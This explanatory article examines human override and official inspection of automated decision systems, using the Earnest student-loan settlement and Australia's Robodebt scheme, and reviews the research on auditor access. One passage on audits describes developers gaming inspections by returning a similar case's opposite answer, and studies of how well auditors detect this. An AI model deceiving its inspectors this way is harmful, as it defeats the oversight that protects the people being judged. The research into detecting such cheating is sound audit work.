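# Human override and official inspection of automated decision systems

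## What override and inspection requirements are

An automated decision system is software that decides something about a person or an action, or that produces a score or recommendation someone uses to decide. Banks use such systems to decide who gets credit, employers to sort job applicants, insurers to approve medical care and governments to pay benefits. Others trade shares or drive cars. Lawmakers have placed two kinds of requirement on these systems. Override requirements give a person the means to change or stop what the system does, and inspection requirements let a public authority or an auditor examine it. Both mainly target consequential decisions, meaning those that seriously affect someone's income, health, liberty, housing, credit, education or safety.

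### One loan application

Earnest Operations, a US company, makes and refinances student loans. It uses models (programs that turn facts about an applicant into a prediction) to help decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a state investigation (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The details of Earnest's lending below come from the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. They are allegations about practices at various times since 2014, and Earnest denies them.

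Earnest designed its own models, so it was both the developer (the firm that builds or sells a system, which EU law calls the provider) and the deployer (the firm that uses it to make decisions). Many lenders buy their models from someone else.

The applicant first supplies personal and financial facts. Earnest's software checked these against "knockout rules", fixed criteria for automatic refusal. Until June 2023, one rule rejected anyone without at least a green card (permanent US residence) before they had filed a full application and without considering their ability to repay. Staff could intervene at this step by correcting a wrong entry or exempting someone from a rule. An inspector could ask for the list of rules and inputs, which may be long. *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), reports that examiners found car lenders whose models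 in some cases used more than a thousand inputs. Those lenders had no process for adequately checking the inputs for discrimination before choosing them.

The model then computes a score. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model counted the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, and the Attorney General alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Staff cannot sensibly adjust this calculation for one person, but they can change the model, which changes every later score. An inspector can test whether a better model was available. Under the CFPB's practice as of January 2025, examiners at credit card lenders compared outcomes by race and then built alternative models with the same type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting about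 as well.

Next the software applies a threshold. Earnest's score came with a recommendation to approve or refuse and, for approvals, a rate. An intervention point is any place where a person can change, delay or stop the outcome, and this is the most obvious one in the process. Until 2018 Earnest's underwriters, the staff who judge applications, could set the recommendation aside, although written policy reserved exceptions for a senior credit officer or a committee. Human override is this power to disregard or reverse a system's output in a particular case. Overrides did not obviously make Earnest's lending fairer. An underwriter could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Earnest also had no set practice for recording these exceptions, so an inspector would later have struggled to tell the model's refusals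 from the underwriters'.

A stop control halts the whole system. At a lender, it might be a switch that takes the model offline and sends every application to staff. If the model is faulty, an underwriter can overturn one applicant's refusal, but the model keeps running for later applicants until a manager switches it off. Switching it off does not help the people it has already refused. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example of both interventions, in which a radiologist corrects one AI-generated report and the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions.

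The lender now sends the refusal, and US law requires it to give specific reasons. Earnest's staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the factors the scoring model used. When the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest also used another model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes that model failed to produce a specific reason, and the application went to an employee who could not see why the scoring model had refused it.

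The duty to give reasons is a disclosure rule, meaning one that requires telling affected people, customers, regulators or the public that a system is in use, how it works or how it performs. The refused applicant gets a few reasons for one decision and has nothing to compare them with. By contrast, the settlement lets the Attorney General request raw data and documents about Earnest's Massachusetts customers, though the Attorney General must protect Earnest's confidential information. An official could use that material to check whether the stated reasons match the factors the model actually used.

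Human review is the examination of a decision by a person, either before the decision takes effect or after the applicant complains. Review beforehand can catch an error before it does damage, but it delays everyone. Review afterwards covers only the people who ask for it, and a student may have missed the deadline for fees by then. In the EU, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023) applies to lenders that assess creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. Their customers can demand an explanation and give their own point of view. Guillem Izquierdo explains in *Los derechos del consumidor* that they can also ask for a review of both the assessment and its outcome. The rules began to apply on 20 November 2026, and two days later Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported that implementation still varied between countries.

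An inspection differs from an audit, although people often use the words as synonyms. In an inspection, a public authority uses legal powers to examine a system, its records or its code, as the Attorney General did in the Earnest case. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria, by the firm itself or by an outside auditor. An outside auditor without legal powers sees only what the firm agrees to show. The settlement requires Earnest to audit itself by testing its underwriting models against fair-lending law every year.

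### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation often use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without them, a role Baum and Laux compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them, which they compare to a switch.

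An underwriter who must click "approve" before each of a lender's refusal letters goes out is in the loop. This is true even if the underwriter routinely approves hundreds of letters an hour, because no letter can go out without that approval. If the letters instead go out at five o'clock unless the underwriter pulls one, the underwriter is on the loop, though the work may look much the same on screen. Under this second arrangement, all the letters would still go out if the underwriter fell ill, whereas under the first none would.

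On-the-loop supervision can happen at different times. An underwriter who watches decisions as they arrive can still change them, whereas one who reads last month's logs can only change how the system treats later applicants. Baum and Laux classify supervision as real-time if the person can act before a decision takes effect, however many hours pass, so a weekly batch that staff check before release counts as real-time supervision with a delay. They also include a person who sets limits in advance, such as the largest loan the model may grant on its own, if that person can revise the limits in response to how the system behaves.

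Neither position guarantees a real check. In nominal review, a person signs off without the time, information or authority to disagree. Even a reviewer who has all three can be misled by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Baum and Laux argue that a prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in the loop. They read the EU's AI Act as calling for the first, while the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) seems at first sight to demand the second. Their argument rests on the structure of the two roles, not on measured error rates. It seems right for the underwriter with hundreds of letters an hour. Requiring approval first still has one advantage when staff are short, because refusals pile up instead of going out unseen.

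According to Gaube and colleagues, a supervisor can step in only if signs of trouble arrive in time and in a form the supervisor can interpret, and if the supervisor has the authority, skill and willingness to act. The Earnest employees who had to explain refusals without seeing how the model reached them lacked such signs.

### What an inspector may see

How much an inspection or audit can establish depends on what the firm hands over. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (running inputs and observing outputs), white-box access (the model's full inner workings) and outside-the-box access (documents, code, data and other context). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies building the most advanced AI models, has a longer inventory that runs from press coverage to logs and model parameters.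 Applied to the lender, and ordered roughly from least to most access, the levels look like this:

| What the inspector gets | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public statements | What the lender promises about its lending | Whether the promises are true |
| Documentation | Which inputs and rules the lender chose, why, and how its own tests came out | Whether staff and software follow the documents |
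| Logs | The inputs, score, override and outcome for each real application | Anything nobody recorded, or how the system would treat a different applicant |
| Ability to run test inputs | How the decision changes when one fact changes, and gaps between groups | Why the system answers as it does, or what it does with inputs nobody tries |
| Training data | The past cases the model learned from, with their errors and omissions | What the model made of them |
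| Source code | Knockout rules, thresholds and the steps that turn data into a score | The numerical weights, where the model learned them from data |
| Model parameters | Those weights, which let an inspector trace how a score arises | Where the data came from, or what staff did with the score |

An auditor who has only procedural documents can give assurance about what a policy is meant to do but not about whether it works, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. An inspector reading the policy would have found a sensible control, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the officer never received any certifications.

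Logs record how a system is used in practice, and the settlement requires Earnest to keep them for four years. For each application, Earnest must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction and the result. It must also record the repayment history of loans that applicants accepted. Refused applicants have no such history, so even with perfect logs, it is far easier to identify loans that Earnest should not have made than mistaken refusals.

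Test inputs are more disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to run them as the minimum an auditor needs, partly because the answers are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the firm connects the auditor to the real system and passes on its real answers. Casper and colleagues warned that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

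In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how many queries each could make and how much of the audited model's inner workings it could see. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups' average results, where a gap of 1 would mean approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

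In another task, the developer cheated by answering a question about one case with the model's answer to a similar case that had the opposite result. This is as if a lender, asked about an applicant it had refused, reported the approval of a very similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Access to the raw score behind the answer raised auditors' results by 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers raised them by about 0.11 more, but the average auditor was still far from reliable.

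The models in both tasks were simulated and took five inputs, far fewer than a lender's thousand, so the exact figures will not carry over. The general pattern probably will. An authority can learn a lot about a racial gap by submitting many queries, but it needs more access if it suspects the firm of faking its answers. Goyal and colleagues did not test logs, but these may offer an easier check, since an inspector could resubmit old applications and compare the answers with the recorded decisions.

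The levels in the table are not strictly cumulative. An inspector with code and parameters typically still lacks the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, and the data can matter more. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed a later student-loan model at least partly to replicate its earlier, arbitrary decisions on refinancing. The code of such a model could look ordinary, because the problem would be in the examples it learned from.

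Each further level also brings the inspector closer to being able to rebuild the system. Firms therefore often object that the material is a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential.

### Who knows what

The affected person knows their own circumstances and the reasons in the letter, but usually not how the score works or how other applicants fared. The deployer knows its applicants, the outcomes and, if it keeps records, its overrides. If it bought the model, it may know little about how the model works. The developer knows the design and the training data, though perhaps not what the deployer's staff do with the score. An auditor's knowledge depends on their access. An authority can compel others to disclose more, provided it knows what to ask for and has staff who can understand the answers. *Towards Auditing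 AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly concludes that, for AI systems generally, internal teams have the deepest technical access, outsiders often see behaviour that controlled tests miss, and no single party sees everything.

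## The argument for override and inspection, and the commercial objections

The usual case for human override and official inspection is that they prevent mistakes whose cost would otherwise fall on the people being judged. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Automated decision systems make errors that their designers did not foresee, and repeat them at scale.
2. Some of these errors are visible only to someone with information the system lacks.
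3. A person with authority to intervene will correct more errors than they add.
4. Operators will not provide enough of this voluntarily.
5. Outsiders cannot check a system without access to it.

The case for override depends mostly on the claim that people correct more errors than they add, which is the weakest of the five. Someone could reject that claim and still support inspection, because the case for inspection depends only on the claims about scale, incentives and access.

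### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that automated systems make errors at scale. The legal scholar Danielle Citron found in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that no law authorised. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations in that period. A caseworker who misread the same law would have misapplied it only to their own clients. Correcting one rule also corrects every later decision, but the cancer rule stayed in place for nearly two years after a newspaper reported it.

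Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one person looked into it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) retells this story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil as a powerful example of what people fear from machines, but argues against the remedy it seems to call for, a right to a human decision.

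How often a person has relevant information that the system lacks depends on the decision. If the law sets a fixed income limit, an applicant can correct a wrong figure but has little else to add. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that algorithms are least suitable where officials must weigh ambiguous or conflicting goals in an individual case, because an algorithm follows rules set in advance. Sometimes, though, it is better to give the system the missing information than to have a person override it.

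Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more decisions than they wrongly reverse, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a system gets 20 decisions in every 1,000 wrong and a reviewer corrects half of them, removing 10 errors. The reviewer also sees the 980 correct decisions, and wrongly reversing just over 1% of those would cancel the benefit. The more accurate the system, the smaller the share of correct decisions a reviewer can reverse before review does more harm than good. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people often override algorithms for the worse. Even Solove and Matsumi (2024), who doubt that algorithms are ready for the moral side of decisions about people, concede that humans often review algorithmic output badly. In Colorado, caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, and vast numbers of errors still got through.

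Human review may still be worth having when a system is bad enough. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* gives figures for MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, it flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85% of those flags were wrong. When people made decisions with the system's help, about 44% of their fraud findings were wrong. That is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud, and the people may have handled different kinds of claims, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they improved accuracy.

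Invented numbers can illustrate the argument about incentives. Suppose human review costs a firm 4 euros a case. The system gets 2% of decisions wrong and review catches half of those, so it prevents one error in every 100 cases. Each error costs the affected person 1,000 euros but the firm only 50, perhaps for handling a complaint. Review therefore saves the people affected an average of 10 euros a case and the firm 0.50. The firm would spend 4 euros to save 0.50, so it skips the review, even though review would leave the firm and the people affected 6.50 euros a case better off in total.

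The firm would pay for review voluntarily if each error cost it more than 400 euros. Instead of requiring review, a law could therefore get the same result by charging the firm a little over 350 euros more for each error, but this works only if someone discovers the errors.

The example assumes that the reviewer never reverses a correct decision, that delay costs nothing, that the firm loses no customers over its errors and that it must review every case. If all the errors fell in the most doubtful tenth of cases, and the firm could identify those cases, reviewing only them would cost 0.40 euros a case, averaged over all cases, and save the firm 0.50. If only half the errors fell there, the saving would drop to 0.25 euros, less than the cost of review. Lenders also have more reason to check approvals than refusals, because the lender bears the loss on a bad loan, while the applicant bears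 most of the harm from a mistaken refusal.

Errors sometimes bring in money. Michigan law imposed large penalties for unemployment fraud, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million under MiDAS, according to Psyche. Public contracts can also discourage testing. Contractors did not adequately test Colorado's system, or a similar one in Texas, before launch. Citron argued that firms competing to submit the lowest bid are unlikely to budget for testing unless the rules require it.

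Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance advisory firm, uses a formal model in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* to argue that a firm's ability to override its system does not show in the output and decays when the system works well. Customers cannot tell which firms have kept that ability, so they will not pay extra for it. The model is calibrated from legal sources and does not measure how firms behave, but its reasoning fits the incentive problem in the example.

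Citron's count of 900 rules shows how much outsiders depend on access. Citron had to file a public records request, which yielded only notes of corrections, so the count covers only errors that programmers had already found and fixed. The system also lacked an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise found that missing audit trails made automated benefit decisions difficult to challenge. Outsiders catch some errors without access, as the newspaper did with the cancer rule, but mostly the ones that victims notice and complain about.

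Access also has limits, at least for checking human oversight. A regulator can confirm that a firm assigned and trained a reviewer, but Bauer argues that this is poor evidence of whether the reviewer could really overturn an output.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some writers would want people to be able to challenge an automated system even if it made no more mistakes than a careful official. The oldest ground for this is due process, which in US law means, roughly, that the government must give people notice and a chance to be heard when it takes away something important, such as a benefit. Citron argues that automation weakens both protections, because an agency cannot give reasons that its system never recorded, and officials who hear appeals tend to presume that the computer is right. Courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its cost against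 its benefit, so hiring an expert to examine the software looks too expensive when the case concerns one family's food stamps, even if the same flaw affects thousands of families.

Programmers also make policy without meaning to. Colorado's system asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron thought this question was arguably a new rule, and that the public should have had a chance to comment on it. The remedies Citron proposed include audit trails, tests before launch, published source code and a requirement that officials who hear appeals explain how far they relied on the computer.

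*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would supplement rules for whole systems, which recent US proposals mainly favour. Contesting a decision goes further than receiving an explanation, because the person can argue that the decision is wrong and someone has to answer. US cardholders already have a comparable right to dispute charges. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) also calls for both kinds of protection, with regulators testing scoring systems and individuals challenging scores that miscategorise them. According to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, one person's challenge can also uncover an error that affects many others.

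The argument from dignity is that people deserve to be considered as individuals by someone who can understand their situation. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. This interest is real, but preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes because of community pressure. Huq reports that the people who took over had a far lower success rate.

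Accountability is another reason to involve a person, since someone can then be asked to justify the decision. This is a good reason only if that person had some control over the outcome.

### The case against relying on a human reviewer

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are unreasoned or ignore the individual, and wider effects such as the concentration of power. Huq concludes that none justifies a general right. The analysis concerns government decisions, though much of it would apply to firms.

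Psyche published a blunter version of the argument. Research going back to psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954 suggests that adding human review even to a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. Appeals also favour people with money and know-how. Suppose an algorithm that predicts exam grades favours wealthy schools. Wealthy families are more likely to appeal against low grades, including correct ones, while the inflated grades at their schools stand. Appeals could then make the results less accurate and less equal.

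Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one made by a system that performs well and respects due process, privacy and equality. According to Psyche, a mandatory audit or an ombudsman would enforce this right better than individual lawsuits. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the underlying idea as insisting on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

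This is a strong argument against using appeals as the main safeguard, and also an argument for inspection, since nobody can establish that a system is well calibrated without examining it. It is less convincing in a case like Catherine Taylor's, because Meehl compared statistical tools with expert judgement, and a person who corrects a plain mistake of fact is not trying to predict better than the tool. An audit that allows a 1% error rate also does not help the people in that 1%. Kaminski and Urban's combination of appeals and system-wide rules therefore seems better than either alone, as long as appealing is easy enough that it does not become a privilege.

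Green's objection is more political. Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance, and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide that oversight. Green also argues that the rules help officials justify adopting systems they should reject. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, the judge's discretion can't make up for an unreliable score.

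Better oversight would not fully answer this, because a more convincing safeguard makes an unjust system easier to defend. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval. The examples show officials citing oversight to defend their systems, but not that they would have dropped those systems if they could not cite it. Still, asking for the evidence before launch seems right, given how poor it has been so far.

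Oversight rules can also harm the overseer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps, and within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error on its front page. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

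Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish's cases show how this happens, though not how often. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers of a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash if they had no meaningful choice. These are the overseers' own perceptions, and the public or a court might still blame them.

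### What an effective overseer needs

These objections are most serious when the law requires a human overseer but doesn't require that person to be capable of the job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to reduce risk effectively.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough for staff to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Overseers lack this power if the stop button is broken or management ignores their objections by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, even if imperfectly, to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.

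Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of driverless cars who has so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other interests. A racist overseer of university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to mark down applicants of colour. A more ordinary case is a hiring manager who must both find the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software, but sees the two duties as conflicting.

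Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility also requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This helps with the problem of misplaced blame, because an operator who could not see the fault or could not act on it was not an effective overseer and cannot fairly be blamed.

A safeguard can also backfire. If staff must file a report whenever they override the system, some will stop overriding it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small, but they suggest that a rule requiring people to check everything can weaken the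 motivation they need to check well.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given setting. A regulator would have to settle that before using the conditions as a legal test.

### Which commercial objections are legitimate

Firms resist these requirements on grounds of cost, trade secrets, gaming, security and liability. Each objection has some merit but can also serve as an excuse. If a narrower requirement would address the concern and the firm still objects, it may be trying to avoid scrutiny.

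Cost and delay are legitimate objections to reviewing every case. Organisations often automate to employ fewer people. Texas, for example, expected its benefits system to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers. Bringing reviewers back cancels part of the saving and slows decisions. The objection is much weaker against records and tests. Citron points out that these cost money to set up but little for each extra case, and that finding faults before launch is cheaper than finding them through individual complaints. Colorado's system, for example, overpaid food stamps, and the federal government sought more than $10 million from the state. Cost becomes an excuse when a firm ignores what its decisions cost other people. The firm in the worked example saves 3.50 euros a case by skipping review, but leaves the people it judges 10 euros worse off.

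Trade secrecy is a fair reason not to publish a lender's source code, because a rival could copy it, but a poor reason to withhold the code from an authority that must keep it confidential, as the Massachusetts Attorney General must with Earnest's information. Secrecy is hardest to defend when someone's liberty is at stake. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a New York defence lawyer described defendants who could not get information they needed to cross-examine computer-derived evidence because it was a trade secret. Courts, including the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute over credit scoring, have had to balance trade secrecy against people's right to an explanation. Citron goes further and argues that the source code of most government decision systems should be published. That seems justified where the code in effect states the rules that citizens must meet.

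Firms also warn that people will game a system once they know how it works. This is a reasonable worry about inputs that are easy to fake, such as keywords in a job application. It makes little sense for facts that people cannot change, such as the college a borrower attended years ago, or for behavior that lenders want, such as paying debts on time. It is also not a reason to keep regulators out. Developers can game inspections too, so Citron suggests that it may be worth keeping test details secret from vendors.

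Security can justify keeping some details from the public, since a published weakness helps attackers. Citron accepts that the US government's "No Fly" system, which screens air passengers against a list of suspected terrorists, might need an exemption from publishing its code. Even then, an independent board could examine test data, including false matches, and help make the system more accurate. Override and stop controls are also a security risk, because an intruder could use them. This risk supports restricting and logging access to the controls, but it is a weak argument for leaving them out.

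Liability is the most awkward objection, because firms may reasonably fear open-ended claims for errors they cannot insure against. Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Clear rules on what the developer and the deployer each owe, or a cap on damages, would address that fear. Some firms may just not want to create evidence of their mistakes. Lawmakers should give this little weight, because the firm in the worked example neglects review when errors cost it so little. A law that lets firms benefit from keeping no records makes the problem worse.

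The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, reduces that benefit. It includes duties to disclose evidence. Bauer explains that it also lets courts presume, in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, though the firm can rebut the presumption. Because the directive covers harm from defective products, it is likely to help someone hit by a driverless car more than someone wrongly refused a loan.

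## Robodebt: Australia removes human checks from welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used tax records to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their earnings. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Most of the details below come from the overview chapter of the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. The chapter also appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

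### What officers used to check

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared recipients' declared income with tax records for years. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers selected about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

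Robodebt removed the officer's enquiries. Software compared the employer's figure with the recipient's declarations, and the department told the recipient by letter to explain any difference online. If the recipient did not reply, agreed with the employer's figure or could not supply acceptable evidence against it, the system calculated a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The department could then deduct the money from current benefits, send in debt collectors or seize a tax refund. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, of which officers would have examined about 60,000 at the old rate.

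This moved the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who now had to find evidence that they did not owe money, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would raise most debts without hearing from the recipient.

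Before Robodebt, no debt arose without an officer's involvement. Under Robodebt, debts arose by default, and the person best placed to stop one was the person accused of owing it. The notices did not show that person how the department had reached the figure, which is the kind of defect the due process argument is about.

Putting an employee back into the process would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when nobody replied. Officers had protected people through the checks they made, above all by asking the employer. But automation made it possible to skip those checks hundreds of thousands of times, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

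### How averaging invents income

Robodebt used income averaging, which divided the pay an employer reported evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer gave. Australian law instead bases benefits on what a person actually receives each fortnight, so that people get support while they have no income, whatever they earned earlier in the year.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and receives benefits for the next 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, and the software divides that total by 26.

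| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income the person seems to have hidden | None, as they claimed no benefits | 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000 |

The yearly total is correct, but averaging assigns half of it to months when the person earned nothing. It also understates their income for the months they worked, but they claimed no benefits then, so the two errors do not cancel out.

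The resulting debt is smaller than A$13,000 because benefits fall gradually as income rises. Suppose, using invented rates, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, the first A$150 of income has no effect, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would then cut the benefit by A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt would be A$5,525, or about A$6,078 with the penalty.

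If the employer had given exact dates, the software would have divided by 13 and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year, and exact dates would not have helped people whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next. Someone who logged on and truthfully confirmed that they had earned A$26,000 that year would have triggered the debt, and nothing on the screen warned them. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

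Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income.

### A budget measure

Ministers adopted Robodebt to save money. It was part of a package in the May 2015 budget that they expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Those savings depended on doing without staff. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Ministers often mentioned the scheme alongside a crackdown on fraud, although the evidence before the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was minuscule.

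The department had much the same incentive to skip human review as a profit-seeking firm. It saved officers' time and could count the debts as savings, while recipients bore the harm from its mistakes. Recipients also couldn't turn to another welfare department, as a badly treated borrower can sometimes turn to another lender. Government agencies can therefore also tend to avoid oversight, and rules that cover only companies would not address this.

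The scheme did not produce the expected savings. Officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. After refunds and other expenses, the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million, according to a Royal Commission figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

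According to the legal scholar Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), the scheme raised 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, including A$746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people. Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced a 2018 ruling.

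Recipients also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020 on the day set for trial, adding about A$112 million in compensation. The claimants appealed after the public inquiry uncovered new evidence, as RNZ (2025) reported, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The first payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports about 125,000 recipients, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Carney puts the total cost of refunds, cancelled debts and compensation at A$2.4 billion, including legal and administrative costs.

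### Why the checks failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, said no legislation was needed and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it in March.

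According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal. The lawyers had identified the right problem, but they could not stop the scheme or ensure that Cabinet read their advice.

By the end of 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, and the press was reporting many wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry that covered the scheme's legality. Social Services supplied a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The opinion cited no statute or court case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed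 the process to address the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated and concluded that it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence by Withnell or Wilson.

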